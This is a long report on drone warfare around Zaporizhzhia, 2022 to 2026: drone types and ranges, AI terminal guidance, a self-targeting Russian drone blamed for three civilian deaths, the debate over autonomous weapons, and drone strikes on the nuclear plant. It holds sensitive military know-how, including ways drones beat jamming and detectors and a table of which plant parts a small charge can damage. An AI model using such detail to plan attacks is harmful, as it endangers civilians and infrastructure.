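# Zaporizhzhia Oblast: drone warfare, AI targeting and the local IT sector, 2022 to 2026

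## The front line, its drones and the city within their range

Zaporizhzhia Oblast is a region of south-eastern Ukraine between the Dnipro River and the Sea of Azov. A front line has split it since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Russia holds the south, including the cities of Melitopol and Berdiansk and the town of Enerhodar, where its troops seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant in March 2022. Ukraine holds the north and the regional capital, Zaporizhzhia city, a manufacturing centre. In *«Сіра зона збільшується»*, an interview with Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service (Радіо Свобода), the regional leader Ivan Fedorov estimated that about 700,000 people were in the city in August 2026. Moscow announced in September 2022 that it had annexed the whole oblast, including Zaporizhzhia city, which its troops have never held.

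Drones now do much of the scouting, killing and even supply delivery on this front. Their range matters to people in the city of Zaporizhzhia almost as much as the position of the trenches, because it determines which streets Russian drone pilots can reach.

### Where the line runs

The Dnipro forms the western end of the front. The nuclear plant stands on the river's southern bank, about 55 km south-west of Zaporizhzhia city, and faces Ukrainian-held Nikopol across the bed of a reservoir that emptied in June 2023, when an explosion destroyed the Kakhovka dam downstream. The plant is therefore a short drone flight from the line. East of the river, the front crosses open steppe south of the city, passes near the town of Orikhiv and turns north around Huliaipole, in the east of the oblast. Russian forces have taken Huliaipole and were trying to push west from it in early November 2026, according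 to *Армия РФ продвинулась в Запорожской области* on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс.

Russia and Ukraine disagree about how close the front line is to the oblast's capital. On 16 October 2026 Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, told Vladimir Putin that forward groups were five kilometres from the city's southern outskirts, according to Life.ru's *Герасимов* (2026). Gerasimov also announced the capture of Malokaterynivka, a settlement on the way to the city. Ukraine's military responded with a video of a soldier holding a flag in the middle of the settlement.

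Three days later, *«Вогневий терор» замість штурму* (Бурдейна, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, compared the claim with the map from DeepState, a Ukrainian project that tracks the front. The map put the line of fighting 20 km from the city. A "grey zone", where small groups infiltrate and neither army has firm control, extended somewhat further along the E-105 road, to Prymorske on the Konka River. Troops five kilometres from the city would already have crossed that river. The General Staff had said in January that its troops were 12 to 14 km from the city, so for most of a year its figures have placed them much closer than the map does.

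Ukrainian estimates also differ from one another. In September 2026, Купновицька (2026), in *«Турист» із прапором чи реальний прорив*, and Кречко (2026), in *«Це сафарі на людей»*, gave the distance as about 30 km. Russian progress may explain some of the gap between 30 and 20 km, but some of it surely comes from measuring to different parts of the city or from different edges of the grey zone.

Since then, the changes in the front line have been around villages. Костенко (2026), in *Російська армія просунулася біля двох сіл на Запоріжжі*, reported that on 24 November DeepState recorded Russian advances near Vozdvyzhivka, in the Huliaipole sector, and near Bilohiria, and that Ukraine's General Staff counted 13 attacks around Huliaipole over the previous day. On 30 November DeepState recorded further Russian advances near Shcherbaky and, again, Bilohiria, according to Ракурс's *Российские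 войска продвинулись вблизи двух населенных пунктов на Запорожье*. In a June interview published by 24 Канал, *Звільнили 12 квадратних кілометрів за місяць* (2026), however, the commander of a Ukrainian assault regiment said that his side had retaken 12 square kilometres in a month, but warned that Russia was quickly building up troops.

### How a drone strike works, and what stops it

A strike typically takes two aircraft, the first of which is a scout. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that follows the war through public sources, described the Russian scouts in *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). Orlan drones have small combustion engines, climb as high as six kilometres, stay up for about ten hours and can search for targets such as air defence systems up to 120 km behind the front. ZALA and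 Supercam drones fly lower and less far, but their electric motors make them hard to spot with thermal cameras. Russian crews use them to watch for soldiers and vehicles close to the line.

The second aircraft, which attacks, is often an FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap machine that carries explosives on a one-way flight. Its camera sends live video to the pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back the same way. The pilot has to maintain both signals almost until impact. An ordinary FPV drone works 5 to 15 km out on average. Trees and hills weaken the signal, which is why forest roads used to be fairly safe. To reach further, crews fly another drone as a repeater to relay the signal.

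Some jammers transmit noise on a drone's radio frequencies until the pilot loses the video feed or the drone stops receiving commands. Others drown out the satellite navigation signals that larger drones such as the Shahed rely on. The Shahed is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran, and it normally flies to coordinates its crew set before launch.

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by carrying video and commands through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind them as they fly. They also give off no radio signal for a detector to pick up. Armies have guided missiles by wire for decades, but Russia began using fibre-optic drones to real effect in mid-2024. ISW put their reach at about seven kilometres in early spring 2025 and about 20 km that summer. The cable can snag on branches, and the drones that fly furthest carry only 1.5 to 3 kg of explosive,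 enough to stop a car and wound the people inside. In September 2025 a Ukrainian brigade in Kharkiv Oblast still saw mostly radio-controlled FPV drones, because Russia was short of operators who could fly the fibre-optic ones.

Russian units have learned to use fibre-optic and radio drones together, sending a fibre-optic drone to destroy the jammer and then attacking with cheaper radio drones. Some fibre-optic drones land beside a road, power down and wait, for weeks if necessary, until a vehicle comes past.

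A mothership drone is a larger aircraft that extends the reach of FPV drones by carrying one or more of them towards the target, so that they use their batteries only on the last stretch. It can also serve as a repeater for them after release. Ukrainian forces reported on 22 August 2025 that they had for the first time shot down an Orlan carrying two FPV drones under its wings. ISW found in its October update that by late September Russian crews on several fronts were using the Molniya, a much cheaper fixed-wing attack drone, for the same job and reaching targets 20 to 25 km behind the line.

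The remaining options are to shoot the drone down or ram it. Ukraine flies interceptor drones against Russian reconnaissance drones and Shaheds. According to the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, cited by ISW, Russian developers have responded by fitting most Supercams with a receiver that detects an approaching interceptor's radio signal, triggers an evasive turn and jams the interceptor's video.

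### The Lancet and the counteroffensive of 2023

Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive was the first long test on this front of attack drones against a large armoured force. In June, brigades with newly delivered Western tanks and fighting vehicles attacked south from Orikhiv towards Tokmak and Melitopol, hoping to cut the land route from Russia to Crimea. Minefields slowed them badly. They did not take Robotyne, a village about 13 km south of Orikhiv, until late August, and they never reached Tokmak. By 26 November the gains were so small that Espreso ran a Russian military blogger's report of a half-kilometre Ukrainian advance under the headline *Russia confirms Ukraine's advance in Zaporizhzhia region*.

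Vehicles stuck behind mines make good targets, and so do howitzers, which have to stay in place long enough to fire. Russia attacked both with the Lancet, a loitering munition. This is a one-way attack aircraft that can circle while its operator looks for a target. The crew of a scout drone found the gun or vehicle and passed on its position. The Lancet's crew launched the aircraft from well behind the line, identified the target through its camera and put the aircraft into a dive. The scout drone often stayed overhead and filmed the result.

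That second camera gave the Lancet an unusually public record, but one skewed towards successful strikes. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, kept a running tally from the strike videos that Russian units released. Units have little reason to release misses, and outsiders cannot count the launches that produced no video, so any hit rate calculated from such a collection will be too high. The videos also tend to end before viewers can tell whether a hit destroyed a howitzer or put it in a workshop for a few weeks. They are decent evidence that Lancets reached guns and armour behind Ukrainian lines, but poor evidence of how often this happened.

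Gun crews relied mostly on simple protection. They hung nets and steel mesh around their guns, which could catch a Lancet or set off its warhead too early. They also dug in, put out dummy guns and moved after firing.

Russian promoters of the Lancet also claimed in 2023 that it could recognise targets by itself. Strike videos cannot confirm this. Some show a frame around a vehicle as the Lancet dives, but the frame looks the same whether software found the vehicle or an operator marked it and left the software to hold the aim (terminal guidance, a much more modest ability). In August 2025 ISW, relying on Ukrainian sources, reported that Russian forces were using Lancets less often than Molniyas, and gave two likely reasons: a Lancet cost about $35,000, and there were too few specialised operators. A weapon that could find and choose its own targets would still need a crew to launch it, but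 it should not depend so heavily on specially trained operators. The 2023 claim therefore looks like advertising, or at best a description of something Russia had not put into general use.

### FPV drones and the roads behind the front

From 2024 cheap FPV drones took over much of this work, and there were so many of them that they changed life behind the front more than the Lancet had. Soldiers call the strip along the line a "kill zone" because so many drones watch and attack there that any person or vehicle entering it is in danger. Some of the Ukrainian sources ISW collected put its depth in 2024 at 500 metres to two kilometres. By summer 2025 it was at least ten kilometres deep.

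The most vivid accounts of that change come from neighbouring Donetsk Oblast. A soldier near Kostiantynivka said that any vehicle within five kilometres of the line was as "good as finished". Another, near Dobropillia, described men walking up to 14 km to bring supplies forward. Troops stayed in their positions far longer than planned because replacing them had become too dangerous. The wounded are evacuated along the same roads.

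Huliaipole is the clearest case in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how, in the summer and autumn of 2025, Russian forces used drones and glide bombs to keep Ukrainian vehicles off the main roads there and around Pokrovsk in Donetsk Oblast. They also struck the positions of Ukrainian drone crews. Operators from Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation, attacked the heavy drones and ground robots that Ukraine had begun to use for supply once trucks could no longer get through. Gaps opened in the Ukrainian positions, and small groups of Russian infantry slipped into them.

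ISW says only that the drone campaign "likely" enabled the later advance. The Black Bird Group, a Finnish group of open-source analysts, counted more than 15 villages lost in the oblast that autumn. In The Kyiv Independent's *Russia likely captured over 15 villages in Zaporizhzhia Oblast since September*, the group pointed to the weather and Ukraine's shortage of men. These explanations are compatible. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 13, 2025* (2025) names both the attacks on supply and the bad weather, which kept Ukrainian drones from spotting the attackers. Poor visibility is especially damaging to an army that relies on drones because it has few soldiers to hold the line. Nobody has published a way to divide the result among the three causes.

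In February 2026 Ptak (2026), a Washington Times correspondent, spent time with a crew of Ukraine's 423rd Unmanned Systems Battalion on the south-eastern front. The crew flew a heavy quadcopter named Perun. On some nights it carried food and ammunition to forward positions, and on others it mined approaches or dropped bombs. On the one bomb run Ptak describes, the drone reached its target in less than ten minutes, and the bomb missed by a few metres in a strong wind. Many of the men had come from the artillery and infantry. They considered the drive in and out one of the riskier parts of the job, because Russian forces constantly hunted vehicles on the road with FPV drones. When the crew rotated out, they pointed their rifles out of the truck's windows as they rode.

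Over the winter Russia had been fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which let pilots steer by live video far beyond radio range and despite most jamming. On 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine. By 17 February Vladyslav Voloshyn, spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces, reported fewer FPV strikes on the Zaporizhzhia front, though he said Russia was dropping more glide bombs instead. A brigade spokesperson there also reported fewer FPV strikes, along with fewer assaults. Both sources are Ukrainian and ISW gives no counts from either, but a drop in strikes is what one would expect if the satellite link had mattered. A Ukrainian drone commander guessed that Russia would need about six months to find a substitute.

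### The city under attack

The front line is 20 to 40 km from Zaporizhzhia city, depending on the date and the district. This puts the city beyond the range of ordinary FPV drones but within range of nearly everything else. The ranges below come from ISW's August 2025 report, except for the last two rows and the Molniya's lower figure, which come from its February 2026 report.

| Weapon | Guidance | Reported range |
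|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, radio link | Pilot steers by live video | 5 to 15 km |
| FPV drone, fibre-optic cable | Pilot steers through the cable | about 20 km |
| Molniya | Pilot steers by radio, often through a relay | 30 to 50 km |
| Lancet | Operator steers by live video | 70 to 110 km for some versions |
| Shahed with camera and modem | Operator can redirect it in flight | up to 200 km |
| Glide bomb | Satellite navigation, after release from an aircraft | up to 200 km for the newest type |

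FPV drones still reached the city. The first reports that motherships carried them there date from September 2025 and are poorly sourced. One Russian military blogger claimed that drones had struck the city twice as of 4 September and that motherships had carried them there, using Ukrainian SIM cards to communicate over the mobile network. ISW reported this as a claim, and its February 2026 report again cites Russian sources for mothership strikes on the city. The method is plausible, since Ukraine had shot down an Orlan used this way two weeks before the September claim, but a Molniya with a relay could also have covered the distance. The damage of 10 October 2025 is better documented. Geolocated footage shows that a Russian strike hit the road bridge over the hydroelectric dam in the city, then about 40 km behind the front line.

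In 2026 attacks by small drones became part of daily life. By June, local officials were describing a hunt for minibuses and attacks on repair crews (Назарова, *«Посміхається і б'є по людях». Атаки FPV-дронів на Запоріжжя*). By early July workers were hanging anti-drone nets (Парсенюк, *«У нас усе працює, просто дронів стало багато»*, 2026). Nets help, though Russian footage from the previous autumn had shown drones burning through the netting over a highway, probably with thermite. Residents and reporters now use the word "safari" for drones chasing individual people and cars (Cyprus Mail, *In Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia, Russia spreads fear with 'safari' strikes on civilians*, 2026).

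The front had moved closer by the time of this wave, which brings a city into range without any new technology. The wave therefore may not mark the end of the lull after the Starlink block, although it came roughly on the commander's six-month schedule.

Ukrainian defenders said they had destroyed 85 aircraft heading for the city in 24 hours on one record day in 2026, according to Радіо Свобода's *«Гітлер такого не робив, це ще гірше!» Запоріжжя під атаками FPV-дронів*. Of these, 65 were Molniyas, 10 were FPV drones and the rest were Shaheds. The count is the defenders' own and doesn't show how many aircraft got through. ISW classes the Molniya as a fixed-wing FPV drone, so headlines about "FPV attacks" on the city may well cover both kinds.

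Glide bombs do more damage to buildings than drones do. In July 2026 two bombs hit the seafood business of Kateryna Lahuta, a resident profiled in Cyprus Mail. For *Under FPVs and glide bombs, life clings on in Zaporizhzhia*, Terajima (2026) visited Kosmichnyi, the most heavily bombarded district, and saw children on a playground react to a buzzing overhead. One of them shouted that it was a Shahed and they ran for the trees, but it appeared to be a Ukrainian interceptor.

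Reports give casualty figures for individual days. Murdoch (2026), in *The enemy has changed tactics*, reported that on 29 October 2026, amid a record number of FPV attacks, Russian drones hit public transport three times, injuring 14 people, including a 14-year-old boy. In the night before 24 November, a strike killed several people, wounded dozens and brought down part of a five-storey block of flats. These figures cannot substitute for a total, because reporters write up the worst days and the figures for a single night often combine casualties from drones, bombs and missiles.

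The power supply is also a target. On 15 November 2026, after several overnight attacks, electricity failed across much of the city. Костенко (2026) wrote in *Майже усе Запоріжжя поринуло в блекаут* that almost all of Zaporizhzhia had gone dark. The regional grid company said only that a "significant number" of customers in the city and the oblast had lost power, and it blamed Russian fire for the damage to its equipment without naming the weapon. Mykhailo Semikin, the head of the regional administration, said that all important facilities had switched to backup power. The grid company's director, Andrii Stasevskyi, promised to do everything possible to restore power by the end of the day.

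## AI guidance: from locking on to a target to choosing one

An FPV pilot is most likely to lose the video just before impact, when the drone has dropped behind trees and houses and is closest to any jammer protecting the target. Both armies have tried to solve this by having a small computer on the drone fly the end of the attack. In 2026 Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia city with drones whose computers, according to Ukrainian investigators, also chose what to hit. One of them killed three people near a petrol station on 6 July.

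### The last few hundred metres

In terminal guidance, the pilot flies towards the target as usual, finds it in the video and marks it. The software stores what the marked patch looks like, then searches for it in every later frame. If the target drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. This tracking doesn't need a radio link, so the drone keeps going if it loses contact with its pilot.

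At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 300 metres to its target in about 11 seconds. If it is jammed and has no guidance, nothing steers it during that time, if it stays in the air at all. A parked truck may still be there when the drone arrives, but a car doing 50 km/h will have moved 150 metres.

Holding a steady course is much less useful than tracking a target, though the two can look alike on video. The War Zone, a US defence news site, examined early Ukrainian videos of supposedly automated FPV attacks and found the claims of automation "a bit overblown". An autopilot might only have kept the drone on its heading after the link failed, and the target in one video was a parked car.

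Tracking can also fail. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. In May 2025, after almost two years of testing, a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw". Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Quadcopters also struggled to get close enough to lock on. Terminal guidance cannot help a drone that loses its link soon after take-off, and Russia had placed many of its jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets.

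### The TFL-1 in use

Much of the public evidence on Ukrainian terminal guidance concerns the TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), the company said its computer flew the drone for the last 500 metres and added 10 to 20% to the drone's cost. DroneXL (2026) described a newer drone on which the pilot could mark a target from up to 1,000 metres away, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. A person still found the target and committed the drone to the strike.

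The hit rate reported nearest this front is also the least favourable. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* summarises a Le Monde report on the 412th Nemesis brigade, which was operating between Zaporizhzhia and Pokrovske and had bought 100 modules. One of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes had succeeded. In earlier trials with another unit, all of the first ten launches had hit. Twenty strikes is a small sample, and ten hits would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. An engineer quoted in the same report said that reliable guidance was "extremely difficult" without better cameras, especially against soldiers on foot.

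Sources further from the fighting give higher figures. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of around 80% for the company's own Lupynis-10 drone. The makers of another drone with the module claim that it is two to four times more effective, according to Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. But it counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success, so its figures may not be comparable with a pilot's count of hits.

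The module does not need an 80% hit rate to be worth buying. Suppose a crew normally hits its target with 15 drones out of 100. If the module makes each drone 20% more expensive, the crew needs 18 hits to keep the cost per hit the same. At the Nemesis brigade's rate of roughly 50%, each hit would cost about a third as much as before. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) put the price of one complete drone with a TFL-1 at 18,500 hryvnias, about $450.

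The Fourth Law also arranged for units to receive extra reward points, which they could spend on equipment, when they confirmed a hit with the module. The scheme is a good way to get crews to try the module, but it shows little about how often the module fails because crews get no points for reporting a miss. By the time of the Le Monde report, about 20 brigades were using the TFL-1. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of all kinds, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

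### A Molniya without an antenna

The standard Molniya is a plywood aircraft with a declared range of up to 40 km, and its crew flies it by radio. Ukraine says that in May 2026 Russia began testing a version over Zaporizhzhia that has no control antenna. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected*, it carries a camera and a computer instead, and its likely operators are the 50th Varyag Brigade and Rubikon.

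The computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module that the US chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said they found stored images of the terrain on it. The software can match these with the camera's view to follow landmarks and keep to its route without satellite navigation. The officials also said they found code showing which kinds of object the drone's developers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

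Such training involves showing software thousands of images of a category until it can pick out new examples. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the result "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". His description is more sober than most headlines about the drone and reflects how much people decide before it takes off. The table compares the drone with one that has only terminal guidance.

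| Decision | FPV drone with TFL-1 | AI Molniya, as Ukrainian officials describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Where to attack | Crew | Crew, before launch |
| Steering on the way | Pilot, by live video | Computer, using stored terrain images |
| What kind of object to attack | Pilot | Developers, through training |
| Which object to hit | Pilot, by marking it | Computer |
| Final approach | Computer | Computer |
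| Calling off the attack | Pilot, while the link holds | Nobody after launch |

The last row may matter most. With terminal guidance, the pilot can lose control of the drone for the final seconds. An AI Molniya flying 30 km at the earlier example's speed of 100 km/h could not be recalled for 18 minutes, and in that time people may walk up to the place it will strike.

In May 2025, according to ISW, a Ukrainian specialist described an earlier Russian drone, also with a Jetson module, that navigated by terrain and reportedly selected targets without an operator's approval. Russian crews were launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six. That drone was more elaborate, with a laser rangefinder and a large hard drive. Putting a similar ability into a Molniya extends it to one of Russia's cheapest attack aircraft.

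The number of AI Molniyas Russia flies is unclear. On 3 July 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who now advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that Russia had begun using them in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, as reported in Ділова столиця's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони «Молния»* (2026). Four days later, in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he said that they had appeared on all fronts and that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month, which presumably includes ordinary ones. Euromaidan Press reports up to ten Molniya launches a day towards Zaporizhzhia. If the city's defenders really destroyed 65 in one day, that figure cannot cover every Molniya, so it may refer to the AI version or to an earlier period.

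### The petrol station on 6 July

The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gave the first detailed account of the strike, seven weeks after it happened. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station in Zaporizhzhia city. It approached in a group of about six drones, none transmitting a radio signal. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that, near the station, its software selected an object to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

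The drone hit the wall of a building near the station without reaching them and exploded, throwing shrapnel across the area. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, had tried to run. She died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, also died.

On this account, the three people died because the computer failed to steer around a building on the way to its target, not because it had selected them. People had chosen to send explosives to a petrol station in a city and had trained the software to look for propane tanks. Local air defence officials said that other test flights had aimed at petrol pumps and military recruitment centres. The officials did not know why Russia had picked these targets.

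### How good is the evidence?

Ukrainian forensic investigators, officers and drone experts examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city. The New York Times could check only part of what they found. Officials showed its reporters two unexploded AI drones. The reporters photographed the computer inside each and sent the pictures to Nvidia, which confirmed that the modules were Jetson Orins. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, points out that the published photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people.

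Each piece of physical evidence has a possible explanation other than a drone choosing its own target. The missing antenna and radio silence rule out a pilot on a radio link, but a pilot could also control a drone through a fibre-optic cable. Beskrestnov says Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya, although the officials do not describe a cable. The Jetson could also have been there only for navigation, guiding the drone to a fixed point. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is good evidence of that, but it cannot show what the software did on 6 July. The code and its list of target types are far more relevant to that question, but the only descriptions of them come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in alarming Western governments about Russian weapons.

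The timing supports the officials' account. Beskrestnov warned about autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia three days before the strike, and Ukraine had already found similar wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna, so the officials did not invent this kind of drone to explain the deaths. A self-targeting drone probably killed the three people, but it is less certain that the drone was aiming at the propane tanks. Outside specialists could settle much of this if Ukraine let them examine the module's contents.

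Russia's state arms group Rostec publicly offered the ordinary Molniya for export at an exhibition in Belarus in June. The accounts of the strike by Meduza and The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, contain no comment from Russian officials.

Nvidia said that the Jetson was a consumer-grade product "sold to students, developers and startups" and that it did not sell the module in Russia. It acknowledged that resellers offer the module widely and said it could not track every unit after sale. On 12 August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. Its markings gave a production date of March 2025, long after Western export restrictions began. Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Export controls may raise the price Russia pays for such a small, cheap part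 but are unlikely to keep it out of drones.

### Was it the first?

Bondar said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) widened the claim slightly, to the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. CNN Brasil's subheading widened it further, presenting the strike as the first time AI-operated equipment had killed anyone.

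That last version conflicts with a report published two months earlier, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told the magazine that a test two years earlier had used drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut, in Donetsk Oblast, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy speaking about the system at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

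The evidence for the Bakhmut test is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes from someone who makes drones for a living, and Small Wars Journal qualifies the claim with "if true". If it is true, Ukraine's test came two years before the Zaporizhzhia case. There may well be earlier Russian cases too. In May 2025 Russia was launching dozens of drones a day that reportedly chose their own targets, and it would be surprising if none of them had killed anyone. Investigators rarely get to examine a drone that has exploded among soldiers at the front, but can do so much more easily in a city. Bondar's wording is cautious enough to hold whether or not there were earlier cases.

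### Stopping a drone that does not transmit

Jammers do not work against the AI Molniya because it has no pilot to cut off and navigates by images of the ground instead of by satellite. Radio detectors cannot pick it up because it transmits nothing. Beskrestnov wrote in his 3 July post that a drone detector "no longer saves" you. Soldiers and drivers who relied on detectors no longer get a warning to take cover.

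The remaining option is to destroy the drone physically. Police, National Guard soldiers and interceptor crews brought down an AI Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, and Ivan Fedorov, then head of the regional administration, announced it as the first confirmed success against this version. They used AIR and Bullet interceptor drones from the Ukrainian company General Cherry. Both models were already used regularly against ordinary Molniyas and accounted for 43% of those Ukraine brought down in March 2026.

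An interceptor crew still has to find the aircraft first, by radar, camera, sound or sight. Beskrestnov says that the AI Molniya shows up poorly on radar and gives off little heat, so crews may notice it only when it is almost overhead. The drone also carries a charge that explodes when someone opens the top cover, which endangers investigators and may make further evidence harder to collect.

Defending with interceptors also takes more resources than jamming, because one jammer can stop several drones at once, whereas an interceptor normally takes on one. Russian crews have been launching AI Molniyas in waves, so the defenders need enough interceptors and enough people to fly them. Automation is one way to reduce the number of people needed. Small Wars Journal reports that the Ukrainian manufacturer behind the Bakhmut claim is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a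 human only at the last step.

### The argument over self-targeting drones

The International Red Cross and human rights groups oppose weapons that select targets without human involvement. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and these groups argue that this takes human judgement. Software may correctly identify a propane tank but not determine whether it is a lawful target or who is standing next to it. When a drone that selects its own targets kills the wrong people, the programmer, the commander and the government that approved the test can each blame the others. The UN has called for a ban, but no binding treaty deals specifically with these weapons.

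Ukraine's case for autonomy starts from its shortage of soldiers. Shortly after losing his post as defence minister in July, Mykhailo Fedorov told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that robots and drones "should be doing the fighting wherever possible". In an earlier interview, RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, he presented remote operation and then autonomy as the response to Rubikon's hunt for Ukrainian drone crews. Protecting crews does not by itself require a machine to choose the target, because remote control over a secure link would also get pilots away from the front. The stronger military reason for autonomy is that jamming can cut the link.

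Some experts go further and argue that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because software that identifies its target before striking can be safer than a shell or bomb that hits whatever is there. People in Zaporizhzhia, who live under glide bombs, might find this reasonable. But the argument holds only if whoever trains the software wants to spare civilians. At the petrol station, better recognition would only have helped the drone hit a tank of gas in a city.

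Zaporizhzhia also complicates the argument for keeping a human in the loop. The pilots who chase minibuses and pedestrians through the city can see whom they are attacking, so human control does not guarantee restraint. But a pilot can decide to stop, and some might. Removing pilots also removes a practical limit on the number of attacks. Russia has been short of trained operators for both Lancets and fibre-optic drones, and a drone that needs only a launch crew would ease that shortage.

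Ukraine has been moving in the same direction as Russia. CSIS found that humans still made the decisions to strike, but Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested a drone in occupied Crimea that chose targets with no radio link to a pilot. It was not yet in mass production, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the tests. LB.ua's *«Спинити розвиток вже неможливо»* (2026) describes another drone, the Bumblebee, from a company owned by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Ukraine's Khartia brigade said in March that the Bumblebee could pick out a target from a database and attack with or without a pilot. A Ukrainian soldier told Радіо Свобода that the AI could detect a target from a kilometre away, before he could see it. The manufacturer had said in 2025 that FPV cameras failed at half that distance.

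Neither government seems willing to wait for a treaty. Beskrestnov expects Russia to put the same technology into Shaheds, which would extend it far beyond the front. By late October, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

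## Drone strikes at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, runs the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant in Enerhodar, across the Dnipro from Ukrainian troops. Drones have hit the plant itself since April 2024, and in 2026 they reportedly killed several of its workers. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that there had been no radiation release or loss of reactor cooling as of September.

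Much of what outsiders know comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog, which has had a team at the plant since September 2022. The team can measure radiation and examine damage, but it needs permission from the plant's Russian management to enter a building. When the team can't inspect something itself, the IAEA can only pass on what the plant or the Russian government has told it.

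### Why a shut-down plant still needs electricity

None of the six reactors has produced power since 2022, but their fuel still gives off heat because the radioactive material left over from splitting uranium keeps decaying. A reactor of this size gives off about 200 megawatts of heat just after it shuts down. By a standard approximation, that falls to about half a megawatt after four years, or as much as 250 electric kettles.

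Pumps circulate water to carry the heat away, and they normally run on off-site power (electricity from the outside grid). If the pumps stop, the water slowly warms. If no heat escaped, half a megawatt would warm the roughly 300 tonnes of water in one reactor's cooling circuit by 60°C in just under two days. Once boiling, the water would boil away at about 20 tonnes a day. If it no longer covered the fuel, the metal tubes around the fuel could overheat and crack, releasing radioactive material. The spent fuel pools need cooling for the same reason.

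An accident would therefore take days or weeks to develop, giving staff time to restore power or add water. Emergency diesel generators start automatically when the grid connection fails and can run the pumps as long as they have fuel and people to look after them.

### What a small charge can damage

The 1.5 to 3 kg of explosive on a long-range fibre-optic drone is far too little to break into a reactor building.

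| Part of the plant | Protection | Likely effect of a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors and spent fuel pools | Concrete shells more than a metre thick | Scorches or chips the outside |
| Dry spent fuel store | Heavy concrete casks, outdoors | Damages the surface of a cask |
| Turbine buildings | Ordinary walls and metal cladding | Makes a hole or starts a fire |
| Outdoor cooling equipment | Little, but the plant has spares | Breaks pipes or spray nozzles |
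| Power lines and substations | Almost none, over many kilometres | Cuts a cable or disables a transformer |
| Staff | None on the way to work | Kills or injures people |

One such hit is unlikely to stop the cooling. It would be more dangerous if it broke cooling equipment or killed its operators while the plant was already running on diesel generators. A larger drone such as a Shahed could do more damage because it carries a much bigger warhead.

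### The hits of 2024

On 7 April 2024, IAEA inspectors visited three places on the site and found drone remains. They saw light scorching on the dome of the Unit 6 reactor building, where surveillance and communications equipment appeared to have been the target. They also saw blood next to a damaged military vehicle outside a laboratory. They concluded that the damage had not compromised nuclear safety. Russia blamed Ukraine, which denied involvement.

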